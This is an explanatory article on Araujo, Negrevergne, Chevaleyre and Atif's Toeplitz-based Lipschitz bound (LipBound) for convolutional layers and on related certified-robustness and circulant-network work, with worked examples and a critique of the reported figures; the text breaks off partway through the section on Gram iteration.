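# Jamal Atif's work on Lipschitz regularization of convolutional networks with Toeplitz matrix theory

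## Why the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional network matters

In *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2021), Alexandre Araujo, Benjamin Negrevergne, Yann Chevaleyre and Jamal Atif derived an upper bound, quick to compute, on how much a convolutional layer, the standard building block of image classifiers, can amplify a change in its input. They then used the bound in training to make classifiers harder to fool. All four worked at Université Paris-Dauphine, where Atif directed Araujo's doctoral thesis, *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021), and Chevaleyre and Negrevergne co-supervised it. The thesis contains the same bound. Atif has been vice-president for research and innovation at Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of French engineering schools, since September 2025 (IP Paris, *Jamal Atif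 appointed Vice-President of Research and Innovation*, 2025).

### From a margin to a guarantee

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. It gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount, often too small to see, to make the model misclassify it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace an early explanation of these errors to Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples in 2014. Szegedy's group treated a network as a sequence of operations, bounded how much each one could magnify a change in its input, and found that the bounds were very large.

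The quantity they were bounding is the Lipschitz constant. For a function $F$ it is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'.$$

The Lipschitz constant of $F$ is the largest factor by which $F$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. Distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all the pixel values.

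A known $L$ turns a classifier's scores into a guarantee. Let $y$ be the winning class and $j$ any other, so that the winner leads by $F_y(x)-F_j(x)$. A disturbance $\delta$ to the input moves the whole list of scores by a distance of at most $L\|\delta\|$. The worst way to spend that distance is to push the winner down and the rival up by equal amounts, each by $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt{2}$, which cuts the lead by $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$. No disturbance of that size can cut it by more. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

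$$\|\delta\| < \frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably does not change. Computing the prediction also gives the margin, which is the numerator.

For a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.354 when $L=1$ and 0.0035 when $L=100$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 255 steps, each step is about 0.0039, so the second certificate does not cover even a one-step change in one colour of one pixel. On a 32×32 colour image, the first certificate covers a shift of only about a step and a half in every value at once.

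A large margin does not make a network robust if $L$ is also large. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of ResNet-56, an ordinary deep image classifier, around a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. The margin started at 10.2 and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so by the formula, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. In the same comparison, a network that is 1-Lipschitz by construction, so it can never increase the distance between two inputs, had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

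A certificate guarantees that a model's prediction stays the same within a given radius of the input, even if that prediction is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, does not provide this figure. It trains the model on inputs that an attack has altered to raise the model's error. It often works, but researchers can measure the result only against the attacks they have. Brau and colleagues describe a pattern in which other defences without guarantees looked effective until someone wrote a stronger attack or tuned an old one better.

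### Measuring one layer at a time

All of this assumes that $L$ is known, but after ordinary training it isn't. Araujo and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard. No known algorithm can compute it for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

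The Lipschitz constant of a convolutional network is hard to compute exactly. Most image networks alternate linear layers with a simple non-linear function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. When the set of ReLU units that output zero is fixed, the network is a linear map, and its stretch factor is easy to compute. But a hundred units allow about $10^{30}$ on–off patterns, each with its own linear map, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest stretch factor among the patterns that some input produces. Some methods use heavy optimisation to bound the constant of the whole network tightly, but Araujo and colleagues note that they run only on small networks.

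Most work settles for a cruder figure. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L_f$ and $g$ has $L_g$, then

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(x'))\| \le L_g\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L_g L_f\|x-x'\|,$$

so the constant of the two in sequence is at most the product of their constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give this proof along with the constants of the common non-linear functions. ReLU has a constant of 1, since clipping two numbers at zero never moves them further apart, and it contributes nothing to the product. Only the linear layers remain. Such a layer computes $Wx+b$ for a matrix $W$ and a fixed vector $b$. The $b$ cancels when two outputs are subtracted, and what is left is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. That factor is the largest singular value of $W$, also called its spectral norm. (A matrix turns a sphere of radius one into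 an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes.)

The product can be far too high even when every factor in it is exact. Consider

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ each have spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But $W_2W_1$ is the identity matrix, which has spectral norm 1, because the second layer shrinks exactly the direction that the first one magnifies. Measuring individual layers more accurately cannot remove this kind of gap between the bound and the true value.

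Measuring each layer's Lipschitz constant more accurately can tighten the bound for the whole network, because measurement errors compound with depth. The network that Araujo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 28 layers. If a method overstated the spectral norm of each layer by 25%, the bound for the whole chain would be too high by a factor of $1.25^{28}$, or about 517. If the true product of the norms were 1, a margin of 0.5 would then give a certified radius of 0.0007 instead of 0.354. Overestimates can be larger in practice. Araujo and colleagues tested a very fast bound by Singla and Feizi and found it 29% too high on average for one kernel shape and 44% for another. However, the factor of 517 applies to a plain chain of layers. The actual network also has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, and the Lipschitz constants of added terms are summed rather than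 multiplied.

Underestimates also compound, and they are worse for a certificate. An estimate 3% too low in every layer reduces the product to about 43% of its correct value. The stated radius then more than doubles, and the extra distance is unproven.

### A convolution as a matrix

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. Every output is a weighted sum of inputs, so the layer can be written as multiplication by a matrix. Because the weights are the same at every position, they repeat throughout that matrix.

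One dimension is enough to show the pattern. Let the kernel have three weights $a, b, c$ and the signal five values, with each output equal to $a$ times the left neighbour, plus $b$ times the value itself, plus $c$ times the right neighbour. The values at the two ends each lack a neighbour. Zero padding surrounds the signal with zeros, while circular padding wraps it round so that the last value sits next to the first. The two choices give these matrices:

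$$A_{\text{zero}}=\begin{pmatrix}b&c&0&0&0\\a&b&c&0&0\\0&a&b&c&0\\0&0&a&b&c\\0&0&0&a&b\end{pmatrix},\qquad
A_{\text{circular}}=\begin{pmatrix}b&c&0&0&a\\a&b&c&0&0\\0&a&b&c&0\\0&0&a&b&c\\c&0&0&a&b\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix is Toeplitz, meaning it is constant along each diagonal. The second is also Toeplitz, but it is circulant too, meaning each row is the previous one shifted by one place with wrap-around.

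The matrices for circular and zero padding differ only in two corner entries. If all three weights are 1, circular padding triples a constant signal everywhere, and the spectral norm is 3. Zero padding only doubles the two end values, and the spectral norm drops to about 2.73. The circular case is also much easier to compute. Brau and colleagues explain that the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, turns a circular convolution into a separate multiplication at each frequency. For a single channel, the spectral norm is the largest of those multipliers in absolute value. This shortcut fails for zero padding, which most image networks use, because the signal no longer wraps around.

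In two dimensions the same structure appears twice over. Lay the rows of an $n\times n$ image end to end to form one vector of $n^2$ numbers. For a 3×3 kernel with zero padding, and an image of four rows, the matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}T_0&T_1&0&0\\T_2&T_0&T_1&0\\0&T_2&T_0&T_1\\0&0&T_2&T_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each block is a small Toeplitz matrix like $A_{\text{zero}}$, filled from one row of the kernel. The middle row of the kernel fills $T_0$, which acts on the image row at the same height. The bottom row fills $T_1$, which acts on the image row just below, and the top row fills $T_2$, which acts on the image row just above. A matrix whose blocks repeat along diagonals and are each Toeplitz is called doubly-block Toeplitz. Circular padding would fill in the corners and make it doubly-block circulant.

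Real layers also have multiple channels. A colour image has three, and a layer deep inside a network may have dozens or hundreds of input and output channels. Each pair of input and output channels has its own small kernel, so the layer's full matrix is a grid of doubly-block Toeplitz matrices, one for each pair.

These matrices grow quickly with image size. For one channel and a 32×32 image, $M$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or about a million entries. For a 224×224 image, the usual size for the ImageNet photograph collection, it has 50,176 rows and columns, or 2.5 billion entries. The direct way to find a spectral norm is a singular value decomposition, which computes all the singular values. The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows. The larger image's matrix has 49 times as many rows, so decomposing it takes over 100,000 times as much computation.

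A modern computer can decompose a 1,024×1,024 matrix quickly. But with 64 input and 64 output channels, the matrix for a 32×32 image has 65,536 rows and columns and takes about 17 gigabytes to store at 32-bit precision, although the convolution's kernels hold only 36,864 weights. The decomposition would also have to be repeated for every layer at every training step, because the weights keep changing. Araujo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data in batches of 200 images, which takes about 50,000 steps.

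The standard way to avoid this is power iteration. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, and the amount of stretching approaches the spectral norm. For a convolutional layer, each of these multiplications is a convolution, so power iteration can run without constructing the matrix.

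However, the estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes it too small. Brau and colleagues warn that the certified radius, which has $L$ in its denominator, is then too large. Araujo and colleagues objected mainly that running enough rounds in every layer at every training step is slow. They proposed LipBound instead, a bound that needs no iteration and approaches the spectral norm from above.

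## The Toeplitz bound on a convolutional layer

LipBound replaces a layer's enormous matrix with functions of two angles. The kernel weights alone determine these functions. Araujo and colleagues derived the bound in five theorems, starting with a single row of pixels and ending with a full layer. The first two theorems were already known.

### From a row of pixels to an image

Take the one-dimensional kernel with weights $a, b, c$ and its zero-padded matrix $A_{\text{zero}}$. The generating function of that matrix is

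$$f(\omega)=a\,e^{-\mathrm{i}\omega}+b+c\,e^{\mathrm{i}\omega},$$

where $\mathrm{i}$ is the square root of −1 and $\omega$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$. This is a trigonometric polynomial, a sum of waves with the matrix entries as coefficients. The angle $\omega$ is a frequency. At $\omega=0$ the signal is constant, and at $\omega=\pi$ it changes sign at every pixel. On an endless line of pixels, the convolution turns a wave of frequency $\omega$ into the same wave multiplied by $f(\omega)$. The modulus $|f(\omega)|$, which is the size of that complex number, is therefore the factor by which the convolution amplifies that frequency.

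Theorem 1, which Araujo and colleagues took from a 2006 review by Robert Gray, bounds the spectral norm $\sigma_1$ of a Toeplitz matrix $T$ by the largest of these factors:

$$\sigma_1(T)\le \max_{\omega}|f(\omega)|.$$

Multiplying a finite signal by the zero-padded matrix is the same as extending the signal with infinitely many zeros on both sides, convolving it, and keeping only the outputs at the original positions. The added zeros don't change the signal's Euclidean norm, the convolution multiplies it by at most $\max|f|$, and discarding outputs cannot increase it, so the matrix's spectral norm is at most $\max|f|$.

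Theorem 2, from a 2012 work by Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and Crespo, extends this to matrices whose blocks repeat along diagonals. Blocks replace the numbers $a, b, c$, so the generating function $F(\omega)$ is a matrix at each frequency. The bound is the largest spectral norm of $F(\omega)$ over all frequencies.

Araujo and colleagues obtained Theorem 3, for doubly-block Toeplitz matrices, by using the two results in turn. Theorem 2 deals with the vertical direction and leaves a matrix $F(\omega_1)$ that is a weighted sum of Toeplitz blocks. A sum of Toeplitz matrices is itself Toeplitz, so Theorem 1 deals with the horizontal direction. For a single channel and an $s\times s$ kernel, let $k_{u,v}$ be the weight $u$ rows and $v$ columns from the kernel's centre. The bound is

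$$\sigma_1(M)\le \max_{\omega_1,\omega_2}|f(\omega_1,\omega_2)|,\qquad f(\omega_1,\omega_2)=\sum_{u,v=-d}^{d}k_{u,v}\,e^{\mathrm{i}(u\omega_1+v\omega_2)}.$$

Here $d$ is $s/2$ rounded down, which is 1 for a 3×3 kernel, so the sum has nine terms. The sum does not depend on the image size, so the same calculation covers 32×32 and 224×224 images.

A blur kernel shows how much the bound gives away. Apply the weights (1, 2, 1) along the rows and again along the columns, which gives the 3×3 kernel

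$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad f(\omega_1,\omega_2)=(2+2\cos\omega_1)(2+2\cos\omega_2).$$

The maximum is at $\omega_1=\omega_2=0$, where $f=16$. The exact norm has a formula too. The one-dimensional matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 on either side has largest eigenvalue $2+2\cos\frac{\pi}{n+1}$, and applying it in both directions squares that:

$$\sigma_1(M)=\left[2+2\cos\frac{\pi}{n+1}\right]^2.$$

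| Image size | True norm | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 11.66 | 16 |
| 10×10 | 15.36 | 16 |
| 50×50 | 15.97 | 16 |

The gap comes entirely from the edges of the image. To be amplified by 16, an image would have to be equally bright everywhere and extend infinitely in every direction. Zero padding makes everything outside the frame black, so the image that the layer amplifies most is brightest in the middle and fades towards the sides. The fading is more gradual in a larger image. The gap is roughly $8\pi^2/(n+1)^2$, so doubling the width of the image cuts it to about a quarter.

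### Several channels

Theorem 4 covers a layer with several input channels and one output channel. Each input channel $q$ has its own kernel and its own generating function $f_q$. Araujo and colleagues stack the corresponding doubly-block Toeplitz matrices on top of one another, which is the transpose of the usual layout and has the same spectral norm. The bound is

$$\sigma_1(M)\le \max_{\omega_1,\omega_2}\sqrt{\sum_{q=1}^{c_{\text{in}}}|f_q(\omega_1,\omega_2)|^2}.$$

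The maximum is outside the sum, so every channel is evaluated at the same frequency. This matters when the kernels amplify different frequencies. In one dimension, suppose one channel has the kernel (1, 1), which amplifies smooth signals most, and the other has (1, −1), which amplifies abrupt changes most. Their squared moduli, $2+2\cos\omega$ and $2-2\cos\omega$, add up to 4 at every frequency, so Theorem 4 gives 2, which is also the exact norm. Combining the separate maxima would give $\sqrt{4+4}\approx 2.83$, because each modulus reaches 2, but at a different frequency.

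The proof is harder than the earlier ones because a finite image has edges. The square of the norm is the largest eigenvalue of $M^\top M$, which is a sum of products $D_q^\top D_q$, where $D_q$ is the matrix for channel $q$. On an infinite image, each product would be another convolution, with generating function $|f_q|^2$, and Theorem 3 would complete the proof. On a finite image, the product is not quite Toeplitz. A 1976 identity by Harold Widom gives the exact difference between a product of Toeplitz matrices and the Toeplitz matrix of the product, and Araujo and colleagues generalised it to the doubly-block case.

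The one-dimensional blur (1, 2, 1) on three pixels shows what the difference looks like:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}6&4&1\\4&6&4\\1&4&6\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Toeplitz matrix of }|f|^2}-\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}5&4&1\\4&6&4\\1&4&5\end{pmatrix}}_{T^\top T}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two leftover entries come from the part of the blurred signal that extends past the ends, which the layer discards. For a signal $x$ they contribute $x_1^2+x_3^2$, which is never negative. The generalised identity extends this to any kernel in two dimensions, since the leftover terms always form a sum of squares. Replacing each product with the Toeplitz matrix therefore cannot lower the largest eigenvalue, and Theorem 3 bounds the resulting eigenvalue.

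To test how tight this bound is, Araujo and colleagues computed the true norm with an iterative eigenvalue solver and subtracted it from LipBound, for kernels from 3×3 to 9×9 and images up to ImageNet size. With six channels and a 3×3 kernel, the gap was 0.012 at an image size of 50 and below 0.0004 at 224. They concluded that LipBound gives "an almost exact value" of the norm in most realistic settings. However, every matrix in this test was a single stack, with one channel on one side.

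Real layers usually have many channels on both sides, which is the case that Theorem 5 covers. Write $f_{pq}$ for the generating function of the kernel from input channel $q$ to output channel $p$. Then

$$\sigma_1(M)\le \text{LipBound}=\sqrt{\sum_{p=1}^{c_{\text{out}}}\;\max_{\omega_1,\omega_2}\;\sum_{q=1}^{c_{\text{in}}}|f_{pq}(\omega_1,\omega_2)|^2}.$$

Theorem 4 bounds the length of each output channel for an input of length 1. The squared length of the whole output is the sum of the squared lengths of its channels, so adding the squared bounds and taking the square root gives a bound on the length of the whole output.

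### Finding the maximum on a grid

Evaluating the formula still requires maximizing a function over a continuous range of angles. This is NP-hard for trigonometric polynomials in general, but a 3×3 kernel gives a polynomial of very low degree in only two angles. Araujo and colleagues found that a grid search worked better than more sophisticated algorithms, partly because a graphics processor can evaluate all the grid points at once. Their procedure, PolyGrid, takes $S$ equally spaced values of each angle, evaluates the function at all $S^2$ combinations and returns the largest result. For 3×3 kernels they used $S=10$, or 100 points.

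The true maximum can be between grid points, where it is higher than anything PolyGrid has evaluated. Pfister and Bresler (2018), in *Bounding Multivariate Trigonometric Polynomials with Applications to Filter Bank Design*, proved a limit on how much higher. With enough equally spaced samples, interpolation recovers a trigonometric polynomial exactly, so its value at any point is a weighted sum of the samples. Limiting the total size of the weights limits the peak. In two dimensions, for degree $d$ and at least $2d+1$ samples in each direction, their result gives

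$$\max_{\text{all angles}}|f|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-2d/S}\;\max_{\text{grid}}|f|.$$

For a 3×3 kernel, the correction factor is 1.25 with $S=10$. It falls to about 1.04 with $S=50$, but this requires 25 times as many evaluations. Larger kernels need finer grids. A 5×5 kernel with $S=10$ has a factor of 1.67. The same factor applies to the sums of squares in Theorems 4 and 5, because at any frequency the square root of such a sum equals the largest modulus of a combination of the $f_q$ with a weight vector of length 1, and every such combination is a polynomial of the same degree.

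The factor is somewhat pessimistic. Pfister and Bresler also quote an older one-variable constant from Ehlich and Zeller, $1/\cos(\pi d/S)$ for even $S$. Using it once in each direction gives about 1.11 for a 3×3 kernel with $S=10$, which would be an easy improvement on 1.25. The blur kernel needs no correction because its peak is at zero frequency, which is on the grid. PolyGrid finds exactly 16 for it, and multiplying by 1.25 raises this to 20, but the guarantee also has to hold for kernels whose peaks fall between grid points.

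Araujo and colleagues print the inequality with its correction factor, but the PolyGrid listing next to it and the listing in Araujo's thesis both return the uncorrected grid maximum. Their measurements suggest that the experiments left the factor out too. They took 20 kernels from a trained model, estimated each spectral norm by several methods, and divided each estimate by a reference value for the true norm. The table shows the average ratios and the times on a Tesla V100 graphics card. The second row also includes the effect of the missing factor. The labels 1×3×3 and 32×3×3 refer to 3×3 kernels with a single channel on one side and 1 or 32 channels on the other.

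| Method | Ratio, 1×3×3 | Time | Ratio, 32×3×3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipBound as reported | 0.992 | 0.49 ms | 0.984 | 0.63 ms |
| LipBound times 1.25 | 1.24 | – | 1.23 | – |
| Power iteration, ten steps | 0.973 | 4.30 ms | 0.972 | 4.93 ms |
| Singla and Feizi | 1.293 | 1.90 ms | 1.441 | 1.90 ms |

A guaranteed upper bound is never below the true norm, so the average ratio of the bound to the true norm cannot be below 1. The reported averages for LipBound are 0.992 and 0.984, most likely because PolyGrid missed some of the peaks and nobody applied the correction. The tightness test supports this explanation. At $S=10$, a corrected value would stay well above the true norm however large the image, so the gap could not have shrunk to 0.0004.

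As reported, without the correction, LipBound slightly underestimates the true value. It is closer than ten steps of power iteration, which also gives a slight underestimate, but neither is safe to use in a certificate. With the correction at $S=10$, LipBound is a real upper bound but about 24% too high. That is only a little better than Singla and Feizi's bound for the single-channel kernels and clearly better for the 32-channel ones. A finer grid would remove most of this excess, since at $S=50$ the correction adds only 4%. Leaving out the correction is harmless in training, because the penalty uses the logarithm of LipBound, so a constant factor doesn't change its gradient.

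The correction adds only one multiplication, so it barely affects LipBound's speed advantage. In the supplement to their paper, Araujo and colleagues timed LipBound against ten-step power iteration on all the convolutional layers of 17 standard networks. LipBound was faster on every network, by a factor of 4.1 to 12.1. The smallest gain was on a 50-layer Wide ResNet and the largest on SqueezeNet, a network designed to have few weights. For ResNet-152, one of the deepest networks in the test, the time fell from 1,374 milliseconds to 159.

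PolyGrid uses fewer multiplications than power iteration. A 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 4,096 small kernels, and evaluating their generating functions at 100 points takes roughly 7 million multiplications. One convolution of a 32×32 image with the same layer takes about 38 million, and ten steps of power iteration need twenty such convolutions. For a 224×224 image, each convolution takes 49 times as many multiplications, while PolyGrid's count stays the same. The measured gains are much smaller than the difference in these counts, but graphics processors run convolutions very efficiently.

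### Layers with many output channels

A finer grid and a larger image remove two sources of error, but neither reduces the third, which is in Theorem 5 itself. The formula finds a separate maximum for each output channel and adds up the squares, as if one input could drive every output channel to its maximum at the same time.

Often no single input maximizes every output channel at once. Consider a layer with 64 channels and a 1×1 kernel that copies each input channel to the matching output channel. The layer leaves its input unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1. For an input of length 1, each output channel also has a maximum of 1, but it reaches that maximum only when the other 63 channels are zero. Theorem 5 adds the 64 maxima and takes the square root, which gives a bound of 8.

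No layer can do much worse than this. Let $B_p$ be the maximum that Theorem 5 finds for output channel $p$, and let $B$ be the largest of them. Then

$$\text{LipBound}=\sqrt{\sum_{p=1}^{c_{\text{out}}}B_p^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{c_{\text{out}}}\;B.$$

On a large image, the strongest output channel has length very close to $B$ for some input of length 1. The whole output is at least as long as that channel, so the layer's true norm is at least about $B$. LipBound can therefore exceed the true norm by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{c_{\text{out}}}$, ignoring the small gap from the edges. The identity layer reaches that factor exactly.

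At the other extreme, if all 64 output channels have identical kernels, they share the same worst-case input, and the edge gap is the only slack in Theorem 5. Most layers should be somewhere in between. For 1×1 kernels, the generating functions are constants, so LipBound reduces to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. A 64×64 matrix of independent random weights with variance 1 has a Frobenius norm of about 64 and a spectral norm of about 16, so LipBound would be about four times too high. Trained weights are not random, but there is no reason to expect the output channels of a trained layer to share one worst-case input.

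The Wide ResNet that Araujo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has layers with up to 640 channels, where the worst-case factor is about 25. This is far more than the 25% that a coarse grid can add, and the errors multiply from layer to layer. Transposing a matrix leaves its spectral norm unchanged, so for layers with few input channels one can lower the worst case by adding up a maximum for each input channel instead of each output channel. For a first layer that takes the three colour channels of an image as input, the worst case is then $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, but this doesn't help a layer with 640 channels on both sides.

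The published accuracy figures could not have revealed the problem, because both the tightness test and the comparison of ratios used kernels with a single input or output channel. With one output channel, Theorem 5 takes only one maximum and reduces to Theorem 4. "Most realistic settings" was therefore too generous, since layers inside a modern network almost never have a single input or output channel. In 2023 Blaise Delattre and colleagues, including Araujo, introduced a sharper bound based on Gram iteration and judged the 2021 method to be precise only for kernels with a single input or output channel.

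## Circulant layers and sharper bounds

LipBound overestimates the norm of a layer with many channels because it adds up a separate maximum for each output channel. Later bounds treat all the channels together, one frequency at a time. They rely on a property of circulant matrices that Araujo, Negrevergne, Chevaleyre and Atif had used in earlier work to make networks smaller.

The Fourier transform diagonalizes every circulant matrix. If $C$ is an $n\times n$ circulant matrix and $U$ is the matrix of the transform, then

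$$C=U^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_0,\dots,\lambda_{n-1})\,U,\qquad \lambda_j=f(2\pi j/n),$$

where $f$ is the generating function. The $\lambda_j$ are the multipliers for the separate frequencies, so the spectral norm of $C$ is the largest $|\lambda_j|$. PolyGrid evaluates $f$ at equally spaced frequencies too, so for a layer with a single channel on one side, a grid of $S$ points per angle gives the exact norm on an $S\times S$ image with circular padding.

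That exact value can be too low for zero padding. The kernel $(-1,2,-1)$ most amplifies signals that change sign at every pixel. On a ring of five pixels, no signal can alternate all the way round, and the norm is 3.62. Zero padding breaks the ring, so a signal can alternate across all five pixels, and the norm rises to 3.73.

### Networks of diagonal and circulant matrices

*Understanding and Training Deep Diagonal Circulant Neural Networks* (Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2019) replaces dense weight matrices with products of diagonal and circulant matrices. A diagonal matrix has only $n$ non-zero entries, and a circulant matrix repeats the same $n$ numbers in every row. The paper has the same four authors as the 2021 one, but its aim was compression, not robustness.

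Huhtanen and Perämäki proved in 2015 that $2n-1$ alternating factors can approximate any $n\times n$ matrix to any accuracy. For $n=1{,}024$, that is 2,047 factors with about 2.1 million weights, twice as many as the matrix itself. Araujo and colleagues found a bound that depends on the matrix's rank $k$, the number of independent directions in its output. If $k$ divides $n$, $4k+1$ factors are enough.

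Their proof starts from the singular value decomposition $A=U_A\Sigma V_A^\top$, in which only $k$ columns of $U_A$ and $V_A$ matter. They write $U_A$ as $WRO$, where $O$ is a diagonal matrix that keeps the first $k$ columns, $R$ is a circulant matrix of zeros and ones, and $W$ has non-zero entries on only $k$ wrapped diagonals. By Huhtanen and Perämäki's theorem, $W$ can be written as a product of $2k-1$ factors. The same construction for $V_A$ adds another $2k-1$ factors. The middle of the product adds three more: $R$, the diagonal matrix $O\Sigma O^\top$, and $R^\top$.

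For $n=1{,}024$ and $k=8$, this gives 33 factors with 33,792 weights in total, against 1,048,576 in a dense matrix. But an ordinary rank-8 factorization, a 1,024×8 matrix times an 8×1,024 one, needs only 16,384, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer circulant factors for a matrix known to have low rank. Their advantage is that they can also produce high-rank matrices, since a single circulant matrix with 1,024 weights can have rank 1,024.

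A similar result holds for whole networks. Let $k$ now be the sum of the ranks of a ReLU network's weight matrices. If the network's width is a power of two, a diagonal-circulant network of the same width and depth at most $9k$ can approximate it on any bounded set of inputs. Rounding each rank $k_i$ up to a power of two at most doubles it, so each matrix needs at most $8k_i+1\le 9k_i$ factors. A large enough bias keeps every value positive until the last factor, so the ReLUs between factors leave the values unchanged, and another bias at the last factor removes the shift. For five layers of width 1,024 with weight matrices of rank 8, the depth bound is 360, compared with 10,235 from the older theorem.

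Earlier attempts to train deep networks of this kind had failed. Araujo and colleagues drew the circulant weights from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$ and set each diagonal entry to $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The random signs make the outputs of a layer uncorrelated even though its rows share weights, and the factor of 2 in the variance compensates for the half of the signal that ReLU removes. As a result, the output variance stays the same at any depth. Training also went better with fewer non-linearities. The best setting had one leaky ReLU, which halves negative values instead of setting them to zero, for every three layers.

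On CIFAR-10, with each image flattened into a list of numbers, a 20-layer network with about 200,000 weights reached 56% accuracy. A dense network needed 9 million weights to match it. Five layers with 49,000 weights reached 54.3%, while the best competing structured network reached 51.1% with 64,000 weights. These scores are low because flattening discards the layout of the image. Ordinary convolutional networks exceed 93% on CIFAR-10. Adding a fixed, untrained stage that extracts image features raised accuracy to 78.5% with 217,000 trained weights.

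Using fewer weights reduced accuracy more on YouTube-8M, a large collection of labelled videos. The measure was global average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. On summary features for each video, a 32-layer network with 122,178 weights scored 0.685, while a dense network 46 times larger scored 0.773. On the full data, replacing the final classification block of a leading model cut it from 45 million weights to 12 million and lowered the score from 0.846 to 0.805.

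These layers also come with a simple bound on their spectral norm. If $D$ has diagonal entries $d_i$, then

$$\sigma_1(DC)\le \max_i|d_i|\;\max_j|\lambda_j|.$$

At initialization the bound is exact, because every $|d_i|$ is 1. It also shows that a stable variance does not imply a small Lipschitz constant. For $n=1{,}024$, the largest Fourier coefficient of a randomly initialized circulant matrix is typically about 3.6, so the product bound for 20 layers is roughly $10^{11}$.

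### All the channels at one frequency

With several channels, the Fourier transform gives a small matrix at each frequency instead of a single number. Its entries are $f_{pq}(\omega_1,\omega_2)$ for every pair of output and input channels. Sedghi, Gupta and Long used this in 2019 to compute the singular values of circularly padded layers exactly. For a 32×32 image and 64 channels on each side, their method decomposes 1,024 matrices of size 64×64 instead of one with 65,536 rows. The norm of the layer is the largest singular value of these small matrices.

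In the 2021 paper's comparison of methods, this exact calculation averages 0.43 and 0.67 times the true norm for the two kernel shapes. Those figures conflict with the sampling inequality in the same paper. The circular norm on an $n\times n$ image is a grid maximum with $S=n$, so for 3×3 kernels it is at least $1-2/n$ times the zero-padded norm, or about 0.94 times on a 32×32 image. An average of 0.43 would require images at most three pixels wide.

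Yi's 2022 analysis extends the frequency-by-frequency view to zero padding. Let $F(\omega_1,\omega_2)$ be the matrix with entries $f_{pq}$. The norm of the layer is at most the largest spectral norm of $F$ over all frequencies, and this bound is never worse than LipBound:

$$\sigma_1(M)^2\le\max_{\omega_1,\omega_2}\sigma_1(F)^2\le\max_{\omega_1,\omega_2}\sum_{p,q}|f_{pq}|^2\le\sum_p\max_{\omega_1,\omega_2}\sum_q|f_{pq}|^2=\text{LipBound}^2.$$

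LipBound loses accuracy by replacing the spectral norm of $F$ with the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and by letting the frequency differ between output channels. For the 64-channel layer that copies its input, $F$ is the identity matrix at every frequency. Yi's bound is then 1, the true norm, while LipBound is 8 times too large, entirely because of the sum of squares.

Yi's bound still requires a search over frequencies, which Singla and Feizi avoided by working with the kernel alone. For an $h\times w$ kernel, $F$ is a sum of $hw$ channel matrices, one for each kernel position, each multiplied by a complex number of modulus 1. Placing the channel matrices side by side forms one wide matrix, and the norm of $F$ is at most $\sqrt{hw}$ times the norm of that matrix. Three other ways of arranging the weights in a matrix give the same guarantee, so Singla and Feizi take the smallest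 of the four norms and multiply it by $\sqrt{hw}$, which is 3 for a 3×3 kernel. For the blur kernel of the previous section, all four norms are 6 and the bound is 18, compared with LipBound's 16. For a 3×3 layer that copies 64 channels, the bound is 3 and LipBound is 8.

### Gram iteration

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, found a fast way to approach the norm of a matrix from above. Araujo is one of the four authors, but Atif is not. The method multiplies a matrix by its own conjugate transpose, then does the same to the result, and so on:

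$$G^{(1)}=G,\qquad G^{(t+1)}=G^{(t)*}G^{(t)},\qquad \sigma_1(G)\le\|G^{(t)}\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}}=\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i^{\,2^t}\Big)^{1/2^t}.$$

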